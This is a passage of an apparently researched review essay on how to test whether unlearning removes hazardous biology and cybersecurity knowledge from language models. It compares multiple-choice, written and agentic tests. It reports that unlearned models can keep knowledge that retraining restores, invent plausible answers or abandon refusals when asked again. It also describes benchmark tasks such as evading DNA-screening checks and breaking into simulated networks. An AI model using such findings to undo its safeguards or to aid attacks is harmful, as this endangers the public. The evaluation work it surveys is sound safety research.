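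Researchers could find the surviving knowledge only if they knew which questions belong to the same procedure. Publishing a list of those questions could itself be an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. And if the test doesn't cover a procedure at all, no score would show whether the model still knows it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a public benchmark cannot list every area of dual-use biology.

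An unlearning method could leave such a cluster behind if the forget set did not cover it, and Hu and colleagues found that the forget sets do not cover many WMDP questions. RMU affects a whole subject, so it is probably less likely than a method that targets particular words to leave one procedure intact.

Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, looked for uneven forgetting of cybersecurity knowledge. They used GPT-4o to write about 34,000 questions, which seven doctoral students checked, and sorted the questions by the stages of an attack in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then tested language models, including copies saved partway through unlearning, and analysed the answers with cognitive diagnosis, a technique from educational testing. In a school, this technique can show that a pupil can multiply but struggles with fractions, even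 when many of the questions involve both.

In the main version of the technique, the estimated probability that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(f((θ_i − β_j) ⊙ Q_j)).

The list θ_i gives the model's mastery of each topic, and β_j gives the question's difficulty on each topic. Q_j contains a one for every topic the question involves and a zero for every other. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, so irrelevant topics drop out. The function f rises with mastery, and σ turns the result into a probability. Fitting this formula to thousands of answers gives a separate mastery estimate for each topic.

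Lang and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Gradient difference lowered Llama's accuracy from 62.0% to 16.8%, but the model kept some proficiency in "collection", the stage in which an attacker gathers data from a system. It also still worked as a general model, as its MMLU score fell only from 62.2% to 59.8%. NPO, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, lowered accuracy only to 50.1% and left knowledge of reconnaissance largely intact. Two other methods left accuracy at similar levels, 56.3% and 57.4%, but one mainly removed knowledge of a single stage while the other weakened knowledge of several.

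The gradient-difference result is the most relevant, because the other scores, at 50% or more, clearly don't indicate successful removal. But 16.8% is strangely low. A model that guessed at random on thousands of questions would score very close to 25%, so something besides ignorance must have lowered the score. The model might, for example, have favoured a letter that was seldom correct.

The mastery estimates also need caution. Lang and colleagues derived them from the same kind of multiple-choice answers, and average mastery correlates with plain accuracy at 0.93, so they give a more detailed breakdown of the test results, not independent evidence of what a model can do. After NPO without any retain-set training, Llama scored 29.8%, close to chance. Its average mastery was still an estimated 40% and 50% under two versions of the diagnosis, down from 57% and 70%. But the same model scored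 23% on MMLU and received the lowest possible mark for fluency, so it was very unlikely to be useful for any task.

The study makes an uneven loss like the one in the invented example more plausible, but it doesn't show a model that scores at chance and can still carry out an attack. Lang and colleagues also used the topic scores to choose which topics needed more unlearning. They generated extra forget-set material for the topics that had survived, which lowered the models' proficiency in them but also slightly reduced general ability.

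### Models that can look things up

Unlearned models are awkward evidence for the recognition argument because it is hard to know whether the facts are missing or suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are better suited because they were trained without most of the hazardous text. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

Both filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training data and 9% of those in a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training. The weak filter did the same to the main data, but for the final collection, a second model reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless, so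 only 5% of that collection was removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

On the fill-in version of the biology test, the model with the strong filter scored 24.4% and the one with the weak filter 26.8%, compared with 36.3% for the unfiltered model. The average score on four general benchmarks barely changed, at 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo earlier methods.

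These models are small, and the result might not have held for larger ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They filtered out individual tokens rather than whole documents, and this worked better as their models grew. In the largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power.

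O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether models that filtering had made ignorant of a subject could use hazardous information that someone else supplied. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the biology forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. The questions were meant to be ones an expert could answer without help, but a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The model saw only the question in the closed-book condition and also saw the abstract in the open-book condition.

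The filtered models did well on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training. Like RMU, it changes the model's activations on hazardous text and tries to preserve them on harmless text. The two approaches turned out to have different strengths:

| Test | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-resistant multiple-choice questions | Lower than the unfiltered model | Slightly lower still |
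| Fill-in questions | Near chance | Slightly higher |
| After retraining on harmless text | Scores stay down | Scores quickly rise |
| With the abstract in the prompt | Answers well | Struggles to answer |
| After hazardous retraining, with the abstract in the prompt | Answers well | Answers well |

A developer who compared circuit breaking and filtering by multiple-choice accuracy alone would slightly prefer circuit breaking and miss the most important differences between them. Circuit breaking fails when the model is retrained on harmless text, which many users do for ordinary reasons, and filtering does not stop a model from using a document it is given. Combining the two helped with the open-book questions, but no combination withstood both retraining on hazardous text and access to the abstract.

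The open-book test is still fairly easy. Claude wrote the questions so that a non-expert could find the answer in a short abstract, and the model still had four options to choose from. Success shows that the model can read about the subject, but a procedure might require it to combine several documents, adapt them to someone's equipment and work out why an attempt has failed. These models are also poorly suited to a test of those abilities, because the team did not train them to act as chatbots or agents. Even the unfiltered model would probably be a poor guide to laboratory work, so a comparison might find no difference simply because every model scored near zero (a floor effect).

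For a model with a search tool, the open-book result matters more than the closed-book one, because the tool puts documents into the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues more generally that even exact unlearning, which aims to leave a model as if it had never trained on the unwanted data, cannot stop the model from learning the same information from its prompt. The paper concludes that developers would still need content filters.

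O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact but less so for a procedure, where the hard part may be deciding between conflicting sources or noticing what they leave out. Someone can find hundreds of bread recipes online and still not know why a loaf came out flat. However, search can't supply material that nobody has published. The ability to use documents also has legitimate value. A company that runs its own model could connect it to a database of sensitive biology that only approved researchers can use.

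### What a low score is evidence for

Saying that a model has lost a dangerous skill could mean any of three things, and multiple-choice scores are much better evidence for some of them than for others.

| Claim | Bearing of a multiple-choice score near chance |
|---|---|
| The facts are gone from the model | Direct evidence, though it can mislead |
| The model cannot carry out or guide the procedure unaided | Indirect evidence, through the recognition argument |
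| The model cannot help someone who gives it the relevant documents | Almost none |

A low score is most informative about whether the facts are gone, but how it became low matters. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that a Zephyr model near chance after RMU regained 28 percentage points when retrained, although such gains can come partly from reteaching the facts or repairing a damaged model. A score that stays low after retraining is better evidence that the facts are gone, especially if no topic scores noticeably above the average.

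A model is more likely to perform the procedure unaided if the steps are mostly ordinary than if success depends on one obscure fact, because a model with good general knowledge may be able to fill gaps in the ordinary steps. Unlearning methods deliberately preserve this kind of general ability. CUT, for example, lowered Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn dialogue, only from 7.33 to 7.20.

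The usual WMDP test supplies no documents, so it cannot show whether a model would use them. A steady MMLU score may even be a reason for concern, because it suggests that the model can still read and reason, as it must to learn a subject from its prompt. Circuit breaking interferes with reading about hazardous subjects, and RMU might too. Researchers could check this fairly easily by rerunning the questions with relevant papers in the prompt.

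## What appears when unlearned models write their own answers?

A test in which the model writes its own answers is closer to real use than one that compares the probabilities it assigns to four answer letters, because people who want a model's help ask it a question and read the reply. Written answers are harder to mark because they can be correct but unexpectedly worded, partly correct, invented, a refusal or gibberish, and a single score can hide which of these happened.

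### Twelve methods on one model

Fan and colleagues tested the written answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after applying each of twelve unlearning methods. The forget set was plain text about biosecurity, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. Each method ran for 125 training steps, and the team tuned the learning rate and retain weight. Rejection-based methods train the model to refuse questions, so the team first used GPT-4o to rewrite the forget set as questions and answers for them.

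Five of the methods are divergence-driven: gradient difference, NPO, a simpler variant called SimNPO, and two versions of NPO that better resist retraining (NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM). Four change the model's representations: RMU, two hardened versions of it (RMU+LAT and TAR), and representation rerouting (RR), the technique behind circuit breaking. The other three are rejection-based: ELM; DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the model to prefer a refusal to its old answer; and IDK+AP, which trains it to reply "I don't know" to forget-set questions and answer others normally.

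Fan and colleagues marked the answers with an entailment score, the share of written answers judged by another model to imply the reference answer. The main judge is a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the question is why a loaf came out flat, and the reference answer is "the yeast was dead". The reply "hot water had killed the yeast" counts because it implies the reference. "The yeast was fine but the kitchen was cold" contradicts the reference, and "something went wrong with the yeast" is too vague to imply it, so neither counts. Before each question, the team showed the model being tested two examples of short answers, so that it would not fail just for using the wrong format.

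They repeated the marking with a larger inference model and with GPT-4o-mini. A higher score means that more of the unwanted material still comes out:

| Method | Base judge | Larger judge | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
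| RR | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

NPO and RMU had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy on this model, 28% and 27%, but scored 0.02 and 0.16 on written answers. ELM kept more than half of the original model's score. Fan and colleagues describe DPO as the best rejection-based method on written answers, although IDK+AP scored lower in their own results.

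The three judges ranked the methods in the same order, apart from ties, and the 95% intervals for the two inference models are at most 0.06 wide, so the large gaps are unlikely to come from the choice of judge or the sample of questions. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could still make the same errors, and they did not compare the judges with human markers. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared a different language-model judge with people on 360 questions. They found that the judge agreed closely with people, while a common automatic measure that counts overlapping words agreed poorly.

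It is less clear that the entailment score measures recall. In the example Fan and colleagues print, the four options follow the question, and the original model's written answer begins with the letter B, as if the model had copied it from the list. The original model's 0.70 also looks like a multiple-choice result, since Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative, scored 72% on the biology questions with the options in view and 46% on O'Brien and colleagues' fill-in version. If the options were in the prompt, a model that copied one at random would score about 0.25, so RMU's 0.16 would be no evidence of surviving knowledge. Even ELM's 0.38 would then be no higher than what O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored with the options in view. The methods would still differ in the behavior they produce, but the score would not measure how much knowledge each model retains.

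### Lost knowledge or lost fluency

In the same printed example, both unlearned models switch from the correct letter to D, so a multiple-choice test would score them the same. When they write their own responses, neither answers the question. The NPO model repeats the string "@nate", while the RMU model produces "it is not the way it is added by someone".

Fan and colleagues looked for the cause in the logits, the scores a model gives to possible tokens. NPO pushes the logits of all four answer letters down to similarly low values, far below those of the malformed text the model actually writes, so its errors look more like a breakdown in writing. A multiple-choice test then records whichever letter NPO happened to suppress least. RMU leaves the logits closer to the original model's but changes how the letters rank, so its errors look more like wrong choices.

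A low written score can therefore mean that a model has lost the knowledge or that it can no longer write a sensible sentence. To separate the two, Fan and colleagues gave the models two written tests that have nothing to do with biology. IFEval checks whether a model follows simple instructions about its reply, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. On Llama, NPO did substantially worse than RMU on these written tests, although the two were comparable on general multiple-choice tests. The team then repeated the comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B:

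| Test of Qwen2.5-14B | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, entailment score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA, multiple choice | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K, written | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval, written | 14% | 45% |

The two mathematics tests show the difference most clearly. The NPO model does about as well as the RMU model on MathQA, where it can pick from a list, but gets essentially nothing right when it has to write out a solution. NPO's entailment score on Qwen is still 0.28, far above its 0.02 on Llama, so a model can apparently be too damaged to write out a solution to a math problem and still produce a short phrase about biology.

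Retraining is another way to tell lost knowledge from lost fluency. Fan and colleagues trained the two unlearned Qwen models further on three tasks that don't teach biology: solving arithmetic problems, judging the sentiment of sentences, and deciding whether one sentence implies another. The RMU model's score on the hazardous material stayed between 32% and 36%, but the NPO model's rose to 60%, 53% and 70% respectively. The 70% score is well above the 55% that a much larger model reached from the answer options alone, so NPO had almost certainly left a good deal of knowledge in place.

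Singh and colleagues found something similar when they removed harmless historical facts about five topics, including the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Cod Wars, from Llama 3.2 3B. After gradient difference, the model went from giving 76% of the facts to giving 2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 59.6% to 57.5%. Its writing suffered much more. When a judging model compared replies to general requests, the unlearned model's win rate against the original was 0.22, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. Training on an unrelated dataset then brought back 51% of the facts.

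Poor writing does not always hide knowledge, though. In the same experiments, RMU and a method that trains the model towards a fixed refusal had almost equal win rates, 0.37 and 0.36. Unrelated training then raised the share of facts the model gave from 12% to 14% after RMU, but from 1% to 40% after the refusal method. SimNPO damaged the model's writing badly, reducing its win rate to 0.10, yet the model still gave 32% of the facts it was meant to lose. Its MMLU score of 57.7% barely reflected the damage.

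General tests of fluency can also miss damage, because a model's writing may break down only on the subject it was meant to forget. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed four topics from Llama 3.2 3B one after another. The topics were historical events and widely reported episodes in celebrities' lives, all unrelated to weapons. After unlearning with gradient difference, 84% of the model's answers on these topics were gibberish. Its MMLU score was still 57.2%, compared with 58.0% originally, and its replies to general requests were about as good as those produced with the best method in the study. Instruction-following and arithmetic tests would probably have found little wrong with it. The model could still give 38% of the facts under at least one wording of the question.

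### Changing the question

Peleg and colleagues built their dataset, SUITE, to test whether forgetting extends beyond the wording used in training. It has 25 facts for each topic and three kinds of question about each fact. A direct question names the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" An indirect question identifies the event without naming it, for instance by its date. A reverse question states the fact and asks which event it belongs to. Each question has 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them elicits it.

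The team first trained models with several unlearning methods on direct questions only, as an earlier and narrower benchmark had done. The table shows the share of facts about the Challenger disaster that the models still gave. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem.

| Method | Direct questions | Direct or indirect | Any question, including reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% |
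| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 96% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 16% |

On direct questions alone, all four methods seem to work. The last column probably overstates how much survived, because a reverse question already contains the fact and the model only has to name the event. Indirect questions are better evidence, since they require the same answer as the direct ones. On indirect questions, RMU failed almost completely on this topic, while NPO and PDU left about a quarter of the facts intact.

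RMU's failure seems to depend on the name "Challenger". Peleg and colleagues found that RMU disrupted the model's output whenever the name was capitalized, even in a question about spelling, but had no effect when it was in lower case. Adding reverse questions and a more varied retain set to the training reduced NPO's total from 96% to 12% but left RMU's at 100%. These results may be weak evidence about RMU on WMDP, where it trains on long documents about a whole subject instead of questions about 25 facts. Peleg and colleagues are also promoting their own method, which left only 4% of the facts even with the narrower training.

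The results also depend on the strict counting rule, which treats a fact as known if any wording brings it out. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, Singh and colleagues found that this rule raised the measured knowledge of unlearned models by 6 to 28 points. If each of 15 wordings had an independent 5% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed 54% of the time. The rule is sensible for private data, which nobody should be able to extract at all. For a dangerous procedure, it is a harsher test than real use, because the judge has the reference answer but a user would have to work out which of 15 replies to believe.

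No single way of rewording questions is the hardest test for every unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) used questions about Harry Potter and US senators and varied how many related names each question mentioned. Adding names raised correct recall from 11% to 69% after unlearning by retraining on generic continuations, but lowered it from 13% to 4% after unlearning by a version of gradient ascent. Some of the added names may have given away part of the answer, but that cannot explain why the effect was opposite for the two methods.

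The format of a question can matter as much as its wording. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried to remove individual claims made in scientific papers, such as a finding about software that ranks the skills needed for a job. The papers came from computer science and medicine, with a third group that journals had retracted. For each claim, the team wrote pairs of questions in four formats, used one set of questions for unlearning and kept a reworded set for testing. These are the error rates of OLMo-3-7B on the computer science claims after gradient difference:

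| Format | Questions used for unlearning | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15% | 7% |
| True or false | 67% | 0% |
| Fill in the blank | 39% | 17% |
| Does this reason explain this assertion? | 51% | 18% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that the method suppressed particular questions and left the claims mostly intact. The true-or-false results suggest an even more superficial change. An error rate of 67% is worse than guessing, so the model must have been favouring the wrong answer. In the published examples, one statement in each pair is true and the other false. If all the pairs were divided this way, a model that had only learned to reply "false" would make many errors on one set and none on the other.

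Even the fill-in-the-blank questions give two possible answers, so they do not test free recall. In a separate check on 50 open-ended questions, the target answers had become less probable, but the model's written answers were not graded. In some other runs, accuracy also fell on reworded questions. On medical claims, NPO with retain-set training lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the reworded set from 56% to 15%, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 65% to 47%.

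### Ignorance, refusal and invention

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests how often a model that has lost some knowledge admits it. The models answered WMDP's questions on hazardous biology in writing, and the main measure was how often they refused to answer or said they were unsure. The original model did so on 1.85% of the questions and the RMU model on 1.36%. When the researchers asked a follow-up question, the RMU model maintained its refusal on only 0.19% of all questions.

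RMU models often invent an answer. Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of its risk to the heart. After unlearning, the RMU model made up a description of the drug, while the NPO model repeated meaningless tokens.

Developers can train a model to refuse, but the refusals may not last. After RMU and brief "I don't know" training, the model refused 63% of the questions at first and 26% in both rounds. Gu and colleagues' own method pushes activations on forget-set text towards a direction associated with refusal, whereas RMU pushes them towards a random direction. When this method was applied after RMU, the model refused 61% of the questions at first and 45% in both rounds. These figures describe what a model says, and a model can refuse a question that it knows how to answer. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained with IDK+AP refused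 fairly often but still had high multiple-choice accuracy.

Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option to a multiple-choice question does not solve the problem. Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO chose this option unusually often when it came last, but they chose the last option about as often when it was an irrelevant remark about the weather. When the options were shuffled, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant remark 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random guessing.

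An entailment score gives no credit for a refusal, an invented answer or gibberish, but these affect safety differently. Gibberish is useless to everyone. A plausible invention could frustrate someone attempting a dangerous procedure, but it could also harm a student with a legitimate reason to ask. A model that refuses at first may still have the knowledge and provide it when the user asks again. Researchers would learn more by counting each outcome separately. Shah and colleagues did part of this by sorting answers into correct, incorrect but plausible, and hallucinated, a category that included incoherent text.

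### Questions about a procedure

The written tests described so far mostly cover facts. Without the options in a WMDP question, the model has to recall the answer instead of recognising it, but it still doesn't have to plan or deal with a failure. Singh and colleagues chose questions whose answers are dates, names or places because they are easy to mark and hard to guess. Of the tests in these studies, GSM8K comes closest to testing a procedure, since each problem takes several steps that depend on one another. But it covers arithmetic, and Fan and colleagues use it to check what the model has kept.

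A written test of procedure could begin by asking the model to put steps in order, such as mixing, kneading, rising, shaping and baking for bread. A simple score is the share of pairs of steps in the right order, which averages 50% for random answers. Five steps make ten pairs, so a model that swaps only shaping and baking gets nine pairs right and scores 90%, even though the loaf would be a failure. Markers would need to count such errors separately.

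A diagnostic question could describe a flat loaf and mention that the yeast foamed when the baker tested it. A good answer would rule out dead yeast and suggest another cause and a check that could confirm it. The next question might replace the oven with a lidded pot on a stove. The model would have to change the size of the loaf and the cooking time, and recognise which parts of the recipe must stay the same.

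Such questions could give different results from a test of recall. Paul and colleagues noticed that unlearned models often judged an assertion and a reason correctly but failed to identify the reason as the explanation for the assertion. A model with that weakness might keep the facts but become worse at diagnosis. A model could also lose facts and still diagnose well, if its general knowledge fills the gaps.

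Marking is the main obstacle. A flat loaf has several plausible causes, and if a model gives a sound answer about one while the reference answer gives another, the entailment score would count the model's answer as wrong because it doesn't imply the reference. Markers would need a list of acceptable points and serious errors, which takes expertise to write.

A comparison procedure would help separate lost skill from lost fluency. In an invented example, a model scores 80% on writing instructions for both bread and beer before researchers try to remove its knowledge of bread. If it then scores 30% on bread and 75% on beer, it has lost something specific to baking. If it scores 30% on both, it may just have become worse at writing instructions. The original model has to do well on both procedures to avoid a floor effect.

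## What do agentic tasks add, and have unlearned models faced them?

A written answer about why a loaf came out flat can sound sensible and still be wrong, and the error may go unnoticed if nobody tests the advice by baking. In an agentic task, the model has to act, and its score depends on what it achieves. It might have to repair a program, break into a practice computer or write instructions that a laboratory robot can follow. If its first attempt fails, it gets feedback and can try something else. Among tests that need no human participants, agentic tasks come closest to measuring procedural competence.

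### How an agentic test works

The model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can run commands without affecting anything outside. Software called a scaffold passes each command to the sandbox and returns the output to the model as text. This loop continues until the model submits its result or runs out of time, steps or tokens. Many scaffolds follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes some reasoning before each action. The usual tools are a command line and Python, sometimes with web search.

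Scoring software then examines the end state. Suppose an agent has 50 steps to repair a program that scales bread recipes. The software runs the repaired program on ten recipes and compares the quantities with the correct ones. The score depends only on whether the quantities are right, not on how clearly the agent explains the fault or how clumsy the repair is.

A model seldom does exactly the same thing twice, so researchers usually give it several attempts. They then report either its average success rate or pass@k, the share of tasks it solved at least once in k attempts. If every attempt at a task has an independent chance p of success, the chance of solving it at least once is

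1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k can hide a loss of skill. If unlearning cut the chance of success on each attempt from 50% to 20%, pass@10 would fall only from 99.9% to 89%. But pass@k can also reveal a small amount of remaining skill, since a 2% chance of success barely shows in an average but gives a pass@10 of 18%. The average is therefore a better measure of how much skill a method removed, while pass@10 is a better guide to what a patient attacker could get from the model, provided the attacker can tell which attempt worked.

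### Biology at a keyboard

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents three kinds of task that a molecular biologist might do at a computer. In Fragment Design, the agent must design short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. In Screening Evasion, it must design pieces that the safety checks at DNA suppliers would miss. In Liquid Handling Robot, it must write a script that makes a laboratory robot carry out a standard method of joining DNA. Software checks the submitted sequences or runs the script in a simulator, and gives partial credit for each criterion the agent meets.

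The team ran eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they paid biologists to attempt the tasks without AI. These experts had a doctorate or similar industry experience, and at least two years of experience with Python. They had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and exclude samples that a model refused.

| Model | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
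|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (refused at least half) | refused over 90% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (refused at least half) | refused all | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused at least half) | refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused all | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
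| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts, average | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Every model with a score beat the median expert, but the median was low. On Fragment Design, it may have been zero. Kimi's 0.75 put it above seven of the twelve experts, and Qwen's 0.76 put it above eleven. Together with the experts' average and its standard error, these rankings are consistent with seven experts scoring zero, four scoring 0.75 and one scoring 1. Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several submissions and think the experts would have done better with the design tools they normally use.

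The tasks therefore test biology and programming together. Liu and colleagues say an agent can do well on the coding if it can find and interpret the relevant biology, and two of the three tasks let it search the web. An unlearned model that kept its programming skill might keep much of its score on the robot task, because the method is well documented. Screening Evasion has no published method, and the models that attempted it mostly did worse on it.

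Partial credit also makes the scores harder to interpret. An average of 0.75 could mean that a model fully succeeded in three of four attempts, or that it met three of four criteria every time but never produced anything usable.

The team also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high and a commercial kit with harmless test DNA. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot, then passed on any error messages. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the scripts. All three experiments produced the right DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing.

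That success rate was higher than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that in simulation the model sometimes submitted scripts without checking them properly, whereas in the laboratory it had to keep revising until the script ran. Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeds half the time would manage three in a row one time in eight. The errors the tested model corrected were all programming errors, and the experiments never required it to work out why a script that ran smoothly had produced the wrong DNA.

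### Questions and tasks about the same kind of software

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for RAND, a non-profit research organisation. They wrote 61 questions about which specialist program suits a given biological job. Each model answered every question both with and without a list of 53 programs, and could search the web in either case.

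The two formats gave largely similar results. On 32 questions that described a job without context, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list, and all seven scored slightly lower without it. The other 29 questions described a design goal with some risk, and most scores on them were between about 30% and 70%. Refusals and content filters caused part of this drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse on these questions.

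This agreement may not carry over to WMDP. A guess among 53 options is right about 2% of the time, or slightly more when several options are acceptable, so guessing and elimination help much less than they do with WMDP's four. A model with a search engine also depends less on what it remembers, which is what unlearning tries to change.

In the agentic part of the study, the models had to operate two programs. One predicts how mutations help a virus escape antibodies, and the other designs proteins. Each model had ten attempts of up to four hours each at every version of a task. The first task was to reproduce calculations from a published paper. For the second, scoring software checked whether the model had used the right functions and produced a protein of suitable length and novelty, but nobody tested whether the proteins would work.

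Models that attempted the tasks usually took a sensible approach and often succeeded. When they failed, it was often because of a single mistake, such as relying on a file that contained only part of a protein. Lee and colleagues think a user who stayed involved and asked questions could have corrected many of these mistakes.

The questions and the tasks cover different material, so the study can't show whether a model that fails the questions would also fail the tasks. But it gives some indication of how much facts matter, because the researchers wrote several versions of each prompt, with increasing biological detail. For a harmless fluorescent protein, the most detailed versions helped, partly because they gave the expected length, which prevented a common error. For an influenza protein, performance fell as the detail increased, although refusals by the strongest models make this result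 less certain.

If giving an agent extra facts often doesn't help it, removing facts may often not stop it either. This inference is tentative because these were capable models that probably already knew much of the biology and could search for the rest.

### Why a computer can mark a break-in

A biology agent produces a design or a script, and only a laboratory can show whether it works. In cybersecurity, the sandbox can contain real software with real faults, so the test itself can show whether an attack works. The simplest way to check is to hide a secret string, called a flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. Cybench, a set of about 40 challenges from hacking competitions, works this way. In the setup used in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the agent can submit up to three answers, and the scoring software looks for the flag in each. No expert has to judge the attack, and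 guessing has almost no chance of success.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) scores agents without using a flag. It uses 1,507 faults that developers had already found and repaired in 188 software projects. The agent receives the faulty code and a short description of the fault, and must write an input that triggers it. The scoring software then feeds this input to the unrepaired and repaired versions of the program. The agent succeeds if only the unrepaired version crashes, because this shows that the input triggered the described fault.

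That rule can be too strict. Wang and colleagues found 759 cases in which an agent's input also crashed the repaired program. The benchmark counts these as failures, but some of them revealed faults in the software: nine were previously unreported, and 18 were incomplete repairs. An agent can therefore fail a CyberGym task while showing a more worrying skill than the one under test.

### Four models on both kinds of test

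Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) provides the most direct comparison between multiple-choice and agentic tests. Before releasing Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter programming model, Meta tested it and three other open models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and three agentic benchmarks. Each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at every agentic task.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench challenges solved | Hack The Box steps completed | Native-code challenges solved |
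|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% | 2 of 12 |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% | 1 of 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% | 2 of 12 |

Llama has the highest WMDP score and solves the fewest Cybench challenges, while gpt-oss has the lowest WMDP score and solves the most. The models rank almost the same on Hack The Box, a set of practice computers to break into, as they do on WMDP. Across the four models, WMDP accuracy correlates at −0.79 with Cybench and 0.96 with the Hack The Box steps. With only four models, both correlations are weak evidence, and the gap between 7 and 11 challenges could easily be luck.

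The difference between Cybench and Hack The Box may still have a real cause. On Cybench, Meta gave the models no intermediate steps. On Hack The Box, it told them what kinds of fault were present and what steps to take. When a model failed a step, Meta supplied the correct result so that the model could attempt the next one. This makes the Hack The Box test more like a series of separate questions, because failing an early step doesn't stop a model from succeeding at later ones. A knowledge test could plausibly predict this kind of score better than it predicts unaided problem-solving.

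None of the four models fully broke into any of the ten Hack The Box computers, although all of them answered more than 60% of the WMDP questions correctly. This supports Li and colleagues' view that a high WMDP score does not show that a model is dangerous. It provides little evidence about whether a low score shows that a model is safe, because all four scored far above chance.

### Whole networks

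Single challenges don't test whether an agent can link one success to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from first access to a final goal. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it has about 20 computers in four subnetworks, and the agent starts without any login details. A second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system.

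Frontier models can now finish both ranges. In AISI's 2026 results, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. The two models' results on "The Last Ones" are not clearly different, because with only ten attempts each, six successes fit a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, and three fit a rate from about 7% to 65%. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended company.

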